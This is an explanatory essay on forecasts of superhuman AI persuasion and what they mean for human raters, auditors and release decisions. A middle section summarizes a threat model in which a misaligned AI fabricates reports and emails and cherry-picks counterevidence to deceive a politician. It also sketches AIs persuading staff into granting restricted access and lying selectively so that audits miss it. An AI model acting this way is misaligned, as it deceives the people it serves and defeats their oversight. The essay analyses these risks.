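# Forecasts of superhuman AI persuasion and what they mean for human evaluation of AI

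## The 2023 forecast and the people who judge AI output

Superhuman persuasion is the ability of an AI system to change people's beliefs, preferences or actions better than human persuaders can. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which drew 3.7 million views. His forecast matters for politics, advertising and fraud, and also for how companies build AI, because they rely on people to rate a system's answers, grade its work, look for dangerous behaviour and approve its release.

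Altman made two claims in that sentence. The first is that AI will exceed people at persuasion, and the second is that this will happen well before AI exceeds people at intellectual work in general. The second claim depends on the first, but the first could be true alone, for example if a single system overtook people at persuasion, mathematics and management in the same year. Altman gave no date or test, and he did not say which humans "superhuman" referred to. Lee (2023) reported for Fox News the following week, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, that Altman said the result might be some very strange outcomes but did not elaborate.

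The people Lee interviewed already disagreed about what "superhuman" meant. Aiden Buzzetti, president of an American advocacy group, compared a persuasive chatbot to a rhetorically gifted human and did not consider it superhuman. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for simulating threats, thought some AI had reached the point Altman described. He said that if a bad actor programmed a system to misuse data or draw wrong conclusions, it could probably persuade people that it was correct.

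Altman returned to the subject on 17 October 2025, in a public interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he sorted most thinking about AI safety into two camps, one worried about bad people using AI and the other about an AI that sets out to take over. He was more scared by a less discussed possibility, that models might take over by accident. In this scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and begins to subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. He distinguished this from chatbots feeding vulnerable users' delusions, which he called rare and thought OpenAI could deal with. Cowen answered that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and worried less than many of his friends in AI. Altman said he hoped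 Cowen was right.

The 2025 worry is based on ChatGPT's reach and does not depend on the 2023 forecast. In the same interview, Altman put ChatGPT's weekly audience at a tenth of the world. Human persuaders argue for different views and partly cancel each other out, whereas a single model with a single slant would push everyone the same way. That could matter even if the model were no more persuasive than an ordinary person. Cowen's reply is about how much one conversation changes one listener's mind, so it answers this worry less well than it answers the original post.

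### Persuasion, manipulation and deference

Persuasion, as used here, means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether or not the content is true. It does not require intent, which *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves out of its definition because AI systems sometimes persuade when nobody meant them to. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. Over many conversations he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Google had not intended this, and leading philosophers of mind doubted that such systems were conscious. Lemoine was in effect auditing LaMDA, and it persuaded him of something his audit did not cover.

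Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats it as a harmful kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. The boundary is hard to apply because an adviser can steer a listener without lying, by leaving out every fact on the other side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

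Deference means accepting a claim because of its source's record, without assessing the argument. It need not be manipulation, though both bypass the listener's reasoning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of testimony, which is unlikely to count as manipulation even though people often take a credible source's word at face value. Deference is often sensible, as when sailors rely on published tide tables. It causes trouble when the person deferring is supposed to be checking the claim, because an auditor who approves a system's answer based on its past answers adds no new evidence about this one. Siegel advised Lee to treat AI as one should treat human experts, respecting their knowledge without taking it as given.

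### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the numbers in this debate come from one kind of experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities ran a large one, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with either a human or AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again.

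The people who chatted about something neutral are the control group. Opinions shift a little between two ratings even when nobody argues for anything, and some participants may answer differently the second time because they are being asked again. The control group's average shift measures these changes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their shifts is evidence of the persuader's influence. The persuasive effect is the average shift in the persuaded group minus the average shift in the control group, in percentage points of the scale.

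Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and afterwards the control group is still at 50 and the persuaded group is at 55. The effect is 5 points, which is the average shift in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 5 points or if one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. If everyone moved by 5, only those who began just below the midpoint would cross from opposing the proposal to supporting it. Ordinary people can produce an effect of about this size in a quarter of an hour of typing. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 of them through an online survey platform to act as persuaders, and they shifted opinion by 4.7 points on average.

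The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues also asked for a rating before and after, but their control group read information cards the researchers had deliberately slanted toward one side. Their design therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, while the Hackenburg design measures what a persuasive conversation adds to an unrelated one. The two figures are not directly comparable, and neither measures persuasion against no intervention at all.

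### Three bars for "superhuman"

Writers use "superhuman persuasion" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is persuading better than ordinary people. A stronger one is persuading better than experts, such as champion debaters or professional fundraisers. The strongest is being able to persuade nearly anyone of nearly anything.

An AI can meet one of the first two meanings of "superhuman" and miss the other by only a few points. The elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they shifted opinion by 8.3 points. An AI with an effect of 6 points would therefore have beaten the ordinary persuaders and lost to the debaters. Altman's level claim would have been true if "superhuman" meant better than most people, but not if it meant better than the best.

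The systems in the experiment outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points, so they exceeded the expert standard, at least in text conversations between strangers. They were still far from able to persuade nearly anyone. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. About half still did not support it, even though changing their minds on these policy questions had no consequences for them.

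The order in Altman's forecast could fail at the highest bar, persuading nearly anyone on nearly anything, even if AI had passed the two lower bars years before. Persuasion at that level might require a system to understand each listener's life and interests so well that it would already have to exceed people at most other things. It might also be impossible, if some people will not change their minds.

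OpenAI adopted something close to the highest bar eight weeks after the post. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, graded persuasion on four levels. A model rated "Medium" if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and "High" if it matched someone able to change opinion across a whole country. The framework used the word "superhuman" only for "Critical", the level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

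Others have used the language more freely. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the experiment above, gave a talk in March 2026 titled *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?: The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*, which suggests that "superhuman" there means better than human experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the results in *Import AI 462* (2026), a newsletter issue with "Superpersuasion" in its title. Neither usage is wrong, but readers who have OpenAI's "Critical" level in mind will think the experiment found far more than it did.

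### Where people judge AI output

Here, a human judge is a person whose rating, grade or approval of AI output helps to train, test or release a system.

People first judge AI output during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The raters read only a tiny share of what the main model will ever write, so any habit in their choices spreads to many answers that no rater sees. The method works to a considerable degree. Burtell and Woodside cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score rose from about 29 to 59 per cent after RLHF, so people's preferences evidently carry some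 information about what is true.

Developers also use more specialised judges for testing. When a model writes a legal memo or a mathematical argument, they may ask a lawyer or a mathematician to grade it, often against written criteria. Internal or external auditors probe the system for dangerous behaviour and decide what their findings mean. Hackenburg and colleagues include auditors' judgements among the decisions that a misaligned AI could try to influence.

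The last judgement is whether to release the system. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a dedicated team evaluated models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leadership and board. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "Medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only at "High" or lower. Persuasion was one of four categories that could stop a release, and The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* interpreted Altman's October post as foreshadowing it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle those risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

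All of these judges report what they came to believe. Suppose a rater compares two answers about whether a forty-page lease lets the tenant leave early. One says yes, quotes clause 12 accurately and explains it confidently. The other correctly says no, because clause 31 overrides clause 12, but explains this clumsily. The rater looks up clause 12, finds the quotation accurate and picks the first answer. The training data now contain a preference for the first answer, and the entry would be identical if that answer had been correct, so the rating shows only that the answer convinced the rater.

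The persuasion experiments show signs of this. In one part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional canvassers ask people to donate to charity. They told the AI to use one technique, which was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Afterwards, participants rated their conversation partner on fourteen statements covering seven techniques, including emotional appeals and gradual commitment. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all fourteen. The researchers caution that the uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

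Ground truth, meaning an answer known to be correct independently of the judge, exposes mistakes like the one about the lease. If a property lawyer had settled the question beforehand, the developer could compare the rater's pick with the lawyer's answer and discard the pick. Developers can easily check arithmetic and much computer code this way, but usually not a proposed research strategy or a claim that a model is safe to release. For those, the judge's opinion may be the only measurement they have.

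The policy questions in persuasion experiments have no answer key, so the results do not transfer directly to people who judge AI output. A 10-point shift in opinion on a housing policy does not show whether people moved toward the truth. A system might shift voters by 10 points and still be unable to get a faulty proof past a mathematician. Persuasion damages evaluation directly only when it leads a judge to accept a wrong answer, and experimenters have to measure that separately, on questions whose answers they know.

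Altman and Cowen touched on the problem of grading without an answer key when they discussed poetry. Cowen doubted that graders who could not write a great poem could train a model to write one. Altman replied that they might only need to recognise one. He may well be right about poems, because a poem's effect on its readers is a large part of what the grade is supposed to measure. A safety audit is different because whether a system has a dangerous behaviour does not depend on what the auditor comes to believe.

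## The case that AI will out-persuade people before it matches them generally

Altman gave no reasons for his 2023 forecast, but other people have, mostly on blogs and forums. Their case has five premises: training rewards approval, persuasion does not require a correct answer, the best human persuaders show how much is possible, a small advantage adds up over many conversations, and people will trust a system that is usually right. Each premise, if true, supports the claim that AI will exceed people at persuasion. Only the first two also give a reason to expect this to happen well before AI exceeds people at general intelligence.

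The order claim starts with an advantage. A system is not superhuman at general intelligence until it exceeds people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, so the date depends on its weakest skills. Suppose AI passed people at mathematics in one year, at persuasion two years later and at running a company five years after that. Altman would be right, even though mathematics came before persuasion. To refute him, a sceptic has to show that persuasion will be among the last skills at which AI passes people.

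### Training on approval

In RLHF, raters tend to approve of correct answers, but also of answers that are clear, confident or close to their own outlook, and training strengthens all of these features. This can make a model more persuasive even if no one at the company wants that.

This should happen most where raters cannot check the answer. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at moral philosophy and pays professional philosophers to grade its arguments. There is no answer key, so after many rounds the model will be better at convincing philosophers but not necessarily better at philosophy. On questions nobody can check, persuasiveness could improve before correctness does. Like Altman's claim, this is about which ability comes first, but it is narrower.

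However, agreeing with people is a reliable way to please them, so a model can earn high ratings from users without changing their minds. In April 2025, an update briefly made ChatGPT so flattering that some people online began to argue about superhuman persuasion. Flattery may make users more receptive later, but a model that never disagrees with them leaves their opinions unchanged or hardens them.

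Sceptics add that developers have no quick, cheap way to measure real persuasion. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against its tests in seconds, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from each result. Measuring whether a reply changes someone's mind requires a controlled experiment on people, and the results are noisy. Suppose individual shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one version of a model has an effect one point larger than another's. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives about 6,300 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. At 14 minutes a conversation, comparing the two versions would take nearly 3,000 hours of people's time. If skills improve fastest where feedback is quick and cheap, models should master mathematics and programming before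 persuasion.

That calculation overstates the obstacle, because training does not require certainty about any one comparison, and errors tend to cancel out over many conversations. Researchers have trained models to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models, including some with extra training for this purpose.

Companies can also collect feedback that academics can't. A large shop that sells through a chatbot can learn from millions of purchases. A purchase is not a change of belief, and many customers would have bought anyway, but the shop can randomly vary what the chatbot says and compare sales. Simulated customers would be cheaper, but the model might learn tricks that work on the simulation and fail on people.

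Feedback on mathematics and code is faster and cleaner than feedback on persuasion, which is some reason to doubt that AI will out-persuade people before it matches them generally. But feedback on much of the rest of general intelligence is worse. A chatbot can find out within 15 minutes whether someone will donate to a charity, whereas a research director may wait years to learn whether a project was worth starting.

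### Persuasion without a correct answer

An engineer who designs a bridge has to calculate the loads correctly or the bridge may fall down, but someone who argues that the city should build it only has to persuade the council. The argument only has to satisfy people with the councillors' level of knowledge, so gaps that none of them notice don't matter. Partial success also counts in persuasion. A bridge that spans only part of the river is useless, but a 5-point shift in opinion is a real achievement.

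This premise is the most direct support for the claim that AI will out-persuade people before it matches them generally. It means an AI could exceed people at persuasion while still making mistakes that would ruin an engineering project. The support weakens as listeners become better able to check what they hear. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line will rarely accept an incorrect one, so the premise supports the claim best on subjects the listener knows little about.

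Human persuasive skill may be unusually hard to beat, though. Our ancestors who could win allies, mates and followers probably left more descendants, while almost nobody's survival depended on proving theorems. If evolution refined persuasion but barely touched mathematical ability, AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. Similarly, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots could barely walk over rough ground. Evolution presumably also shaped listeners to resist persuasion, which is a separate argument against the forecast.

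Evolution would have refined face-to-face persuasion among people who knew one another, in which voice, expression and status all played a part. It did not prepare anyone to type arguments about housing policy to a stranger. Language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive posts for r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Both tasks reward research and careful structure.

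Some of the most persuasive people in history relied mostly on things other than argument. Charles Manson, the American cult leader whose followers committed murder for him, controlled them through drugs and power games. Daryl Davis, a Black American musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, some of whom left the group. It is therefore much less clear that an AI could do what either man did.

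The 2026 comparison with elite debaters fits this division. AI won in text, where knowledge and speed help most, and Clark noted that people could match it under some artificial constraints. The appeal to evolution is therefore much weaker now for written argument, but it remains reasonable for persuasion that depends on physical presence, long friendship or social pressure.

### The best human persuaders

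A few people have been extraordinarily persuasive. Believers in the forecast say an AI could begin by imitating the best salespeople, politicians and preachers, then add advantages that none of them had. It could know the research on every subject, think for a long time between replies, rehearse the conversation with simulated listeners and never lose its temper. Since different people are swayed by different persuaders, an AI that combined their strengths could also sway more people than any one of them.

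The gain from combining great persuaders' styles depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose each of ten persuaders could win over 20 per cent of listeners. If their chances of winning over any given listener were independent, 89 per cent of listeners would be open to at least one of the ten, and an AI that always chose the right style would succeed more than four times as often as any one of them. If all ten won over the same fifth of listeners, combining their styles would add nothing. The actual overlap is probably somewhere in between, and the AI would also have to find the right style before a wrong one put the listener off.

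The bloggers Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, and nostalgebraist, who writes under a pseudonym, disagreed about whether AI could become much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could do much better. A "super-Hubbard" would have to create a cult that attracted even people who would normally never join one, and nostalgebraist saw no clear sign that this was possible.

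Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value observed so far. He suggested that Socrates might have decided nothing could be colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, because Athens seldom got colder than that. Scientists eventually located absolute zero through experiment and theory, but nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that manipulation can't go beyond what Hubbard achieved.

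Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the most successful cult leader, because people stop calling someone a cult leader once he succeeds on a larger scale. Hitler joined a party with 55 members and became dictator of Germany. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and had conquered Arabia by the time he died. Alexander said the level of persuasion to worry about was the one above theirs.

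The temperature analogy shows that a record need not be the limit, but leaves open how much higher the limit is. It also understates the evidence, because people in every society have tried to persuade one another for thousands of years. That is a far wider search than one city's weather records, though it covers only what human persuaders can do.

Alexander's examples are weaker because they measure political power. Nostalgebraist had asked about winning over people who are normally immune, and a leader can gain power without being able to do that. Hitler's party never won more than 37 per cent of the vote in a free national election, and conservative politicians made him chancellor. Muhammad's success, by Alexander's account, included military conquest.

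Neither side of this exchange bears on whether AI will out-persuade people before it matches them generally. Hubbard's career is evidence that one person can be far more persuasive than most, but it doesn't show whether an AI will become that persuasive before it can run a company or direct a laboratory.

### A small edge over many conversations

An AI might not need to be as persuasive as Hubbard to have a large effect. Suppose a good fundraiser persuades 2 people in 100 and an AI persuades 3. No single listener would notice the difference, but over a million conversations the AI would gain 10,000 more donors. It could also persuade a few capable people, who would then persuade others. A likeable system could do this without being brilliant if its followers had the skills it lacked. Some who make this argument think the obvious first targets are the leaders of AI companies, because those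 companies' models write code that runs in many places.

Inside an organisation, the risk from an AI that has a small chance of persuading each person depends on how many people must agree. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of persuading any given employee to let it use a restricted system, and each employee decides independently. If any one of twenty employees can grant access, the AI has a 64 per cent chance of getting it. If a panel of five must all agree, the chance is about one in three million. Real colleagues talk to one another and find the same arguments convincing, so a real panel would offer less protection than this, but still far more than letting any one employee grant access.

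Sceptics respond that societies adapt to persuasion. Software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, but people notice attempts to persuade them, warn each other and become harder to fool. Rivals also copy whatever succeeds. If one party's chatbot gains its candidate a point in the polls, the other party will buy one too, and much of the advantage will disappear.

Proponents answer that revolutionaries have taken power despite determined opposition, and that a patient persuader can wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. A better answer is that people can push back only if they notice the persuasion and someone with similar reach argues the other side. Both conditions might fail in the case that worried Altman in 2025, in which a single model persuades people by accident.

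AI will gain a small edge in persuasion sooner than a large one, so the premise that a small edge is enough makes it easier to argue that AI will out-persuade people before it matches them generally. But this reduces the claim to its weakest form, that AI will persuade better than ordinary people. The premise gives no reason to expect persuasion to improve faster than other skills.

### Trust in a competent adviser

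*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that believing a persuasive AI will usually be in the listener's interest, because the AI will usually be right, and that the difficulty will be noticing the rare occasion when it is not. The post rejects the common picture of a persuasive AI as a gifted salesman.

In the post's hypothetical example, a busy politician's AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report finds that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong, and constituents email to demand action on an issue the adviser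 said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI selects the weakest. The AI doesn't need eloquence for any of this, because the politician sees several sources agree and does not realise that they all lead back to the same AI.

The author assumes a pessimistic setting in which the AI wants people to believe particular falsehoods, other AIs may collude with it and nobody has taken precautions. Even then, the author doubts that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and expects it to succeed only with claims somewhat outside what they would normally accept. The post lists several influences on belief, including a source's record, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and evidence, and argues that a powerful AI could exploit most of them. A habit of checking claims would be the hardest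 to exploit, but the author expects few officials to keep it up, partly because those who distrust a very capable AI will work more slowly than rivals who trust it.

The post has better evidence that people will use AI than that they will believe it. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to put leading AI models on all of the Pentagon's networks, which means officials will use the models but not that they will believe whatever they read. The post also cites tobacco executives who maintained that smoking was safe, as an example of false beliefs surviving correction. This is a poor example because company documents later showed that many in the industry knew smoking was harmful.

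One reader gave a more useful case in the comments. Police in England banned Israeli fans from a football match, and their decision cited an earlier UK visit by the fans' team, a visit an AI had made up. As far as the comment describes it, the police relied on a wrong answer, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

A footnote to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* summarises an essay in which the blogger Dynomight reached a similar conclusion. Dynomight came to take AI persuasion more seriously because an AI would spend a lot of time with people and have much of their trust. The essay corrects five mistakes in Dynomight's earlier thinking: people are in fact very persuadable, the AI would be everywhere, it could be entirely honest, opting out would be painful, and everyone else would be using it. None of these points concerns the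 AI's skill with words. Even an AI that never lied could become so trusted that people adopted its honest mistakes.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that this was not really persuasion. Politicians already have technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisers are influential, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter thought AI advisers would cause roughly similar problems unless decision makers could no longer follow the issues at all.

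The author replied that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because it would gain trust by visibly succeeding at many tasks and would control much of what people saw, for example by summarising their documents. The author added that human advisers had been less dangerous because each could reach few decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such a capable AI, but still found it odd to call this persuasion when so little depended on the AI's ability to persuade.

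The commenter is right about the mechanism, so an experiment in which strangers chat with an AI for fifteen minutes would miss most of this danger, because the participants have no long record of good advice to rely on. Making the AI less eloquent would not help much. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* recommends avoiding systems that are too good at persuasion and limiting the time people spend with AI, but only the limit on time would do much to stop trust from building up.

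A good record is also weak protection against an AI that lies selectively. Suppose it gives a false answer on one decision in 500, and an auditor checks 100 of its past decisions at random. The auditor has about an 18 per cent chance of finding a lie, and will otherwise report a perfect record. If the AI can predict which decisions the auditor will check, the chance is lower still. The author similarly argues that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time.

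The argument from trust doesn't support Altman's claim that superhuman persuasion will come before superhuman general ability, and it may count against it. Its author had in mind AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research a hundredfold. People would defer to these systems because they were already better at almost everything, so general ability would come first. Elon Musk made a similar prediction on 19 October 2026, when he wrote that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that he offered no evidence that such systems exist. The persuaders he fears would already be superintelligent, so his prediction could come true without persuasion coming first.

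## The case that people are hard to persuade

Decades of research support Tyler Cowen's remark to Altman that people are hard to persuade. The best-known defender of this view is the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda assume. He thinks people routinely check what others tell them, and that they more often reject something true than accept something false. If he is right, a persuader's skill matters less than believers in the forecast of superhuman persuasion suppose, because listeners' own checking limits how far anyone can persuade them.

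### Epistemic vigilance

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Mercier explained that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If believing others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to ignore one another. Chimpanzees come close to this, and generally take no notice when somebody points to show them where something is. Humans rely on each other's word for almost everything, and Mercier thinks they can do so because they also check it. Psychologists call this checking "epistemic vigilance". Mercier prefers "open vigilance" because the purpose of the checking is to let people accept more information.

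The most basic check listeners make is whether a message fits what they already believe. Someone told there is an elephant in the garden notices at once that this doesn't fit what they know about elephants and gardens. A surprising message can still persuade if it comes with an argument the listener can assess, or from a source the listener trusts. Trust depends on whether the source is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell it. Mercier, for example, would trust his brother on most things, but not during a game of poker, when his brother has a reason to deceive him.

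Experiments suggest that people are cautious about accepting others' opinions. When people guess the length of the Nile and then see the guess of an equally well-informed stranger, it would be sensible to average the two, but they move only a third of the way towards the stranger's guess on average. They change their minds much more readily when they see a proof. In studies using short logic problems, people who were sure of a wrong answer usually gave it up once someone showed them why it was wrong. Mercier adds that people who distrust vaccines or believe an election was stolen have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it.

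That last point is weaker evidence than the experiments, because someone who rejects the evidence for a vaccine has often also accepted a false story about it. The same case then counts as either rejecting something true or believing something false.

Mercier also accepts that people are less vigilant when being wrong has no consequences for them. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold just as confidently but rarely act on. People who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 seldom seem afraid that the CIA will punish them for saying so. An opinion about housing policy in an online survey is probably closer to a reflective belief, so a large shift in that opinion doesn't show that the same person would change their mind as much when their own money was at stake.

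Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pressed Mercier on false beliefs that do cost people money, such as the belief that amateurs can get rich by day trading. Mercier replied that nobody has to persuade day traders, because they already want to gamble. This may be true, but a theory that attributes every successful sales pitch to an existing desire would be impossible to refute. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because the control group contains about as many people who were already inclined to agree.

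### Mercier and his co-authors on AI

In the same interview, Mercier said he did not think people should worry about AI making public debate worse, though he admitted knowing little about language models. His main reason was that people pay little attention to public affairs, which limits how many messages reach them. He also expected better writing to make little difference, because even the best possible model could not outdo an experienced journalist by as much as the journalist already outdoes an untrained person. He thought readers would still ask who vouched for a story and whose reputation would suffer if it were false.

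Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier similarly argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, they considered it unproven that AI would make content more personalised and persuasive. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay concluded that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

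Mercier conceded that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive than his books if he could talk to each of his readers, because he could answer objections that the books leave out. Mercier could not see how anyone would do this for millions of people. A chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, although each listener still has to give it their time. Mercier's account of vigilance therefore predicts that AI will persuade better in conversation than through articles, at least when it has good arguments.

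Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without lying, because the process that makes them useful may also give them characteristics that bypass people's checks. It is easy to see how this could work. When a stranger writes 600 careful words in answer to a question, the reader can reasonably take the effort as a sign of good faith. A model writes 600 words in seconds, so the length and care of its answer are not evidence of effort, but readers used to judging other people may still see good faith in it.

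### Small effects of election campaigns

Sceptics' best evidence comes from political campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion and sometimes let researchers measure the result. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and doorstep visits on how people vote in a general election is zero. The table gives the paper's averages for the earlier studies, in percentage points of the vote. The 95 per cent interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well.

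| Type of contest and contact | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The top row means that late contact wins about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Only the figure for ballot measures is clearly above zero. The interval for primaries includes zero, although Kalla and Broockman describe the effects there as clear too.

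Few earlier studies of face-to-face contact were precise, so Kalla and Broockman ran experiments with a national canvassing organisation during elections in 2015 and 2016. The organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions, so that they would not connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then delivered either a neutral script or a slightly personalised persuasive one, in which they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and described the candidates' records on it. Afterwards, the voters they had reached took another survey. When Kalla and Broockman pooled their late-campaign results with earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.7.

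Television advertisements did little better. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In most weeks from March to November, they randomly assigned Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The political advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

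The researchers also looked for large effects that the small average might hide. They found no substantial differences in effect between Democrats and Republicans, between attacks and positive messages, or between closely fought states and safe ones.

### Firm audiences or weak messages

These results could mean that voters are hard to persuade or that campaigns are bad at persuading them. Kalla and Broockman tested the second explanation by looking at the same organisation's results elsewhere. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio in August 2016, they raised support for a Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. An organisation that was bad at persuasion would probably not have achieved either result.

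Kalla and Broockman argue that canvassing has little effect in a general election because voters have party labels to guide them and, by the last weeks, have already absorbed whatever information they care to keep. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a canvasser's information matters more. Rival campaigns did not simply cancel out the canvassers' work. A rival that did not know which voters had heard the persuasive script would have reached those who heard it and those who didn't about equally.

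The advertising experiments do not support the explanation based on party labels. Coppock and colleagues found no sign that advertisements worked better in the primaries than in the general election. Their estimated effect was somewhat larger for the general election, but too imprecise to show a real difference. Voters do seem hard to persuade late in a general election, but party labels may not be the reason.

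Some evidence also suggests that campaigns could do better. The canvassing organisation used its early experiments to find groups of voters who were open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. A Scholars Strategy Network summary reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting. Kalla and Broockman caution that the late-campaign gains could be flukes, because that part of their research was not randomised. In HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, Broockman said campaigns needed much more creativity. He and Kalla had found large, lasting effects from doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights.

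The 49 advertisements may have had similar effects because professionals made all of them for the same race and none could answer a viewer's objection. Their similarity doesn't necessarily show that the quality of a message matters little. In Hackenburg's experiment, ordinary people typing to strangers shifted policy opinions roughly four times as far as the advertisements shifted candidate ratings. The comparison is rough because the people and questions were different, but it suggests that persuasion depends on the subject and form of the message as well as on how firmly the audience holds its views.

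### Missing historical cases

Some sceptics also argue that there is no clear historical case of extraordinary persuasive skill. The earlier exchange about L. Ron Hubbard was about whether anyone could be more persuasive than he was, on the assumption that he was unusually persuasive. These sceptics doubt that careers like his show much skill. If political persuasion were a skill like chess, they argue, the same people should succeed repeatedly in different conditions, yet famous politicians generally rose to power only once or twice, which luck and timing could explain. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to. Once salespeople meet a fairly low standard of skill, they gain most from finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

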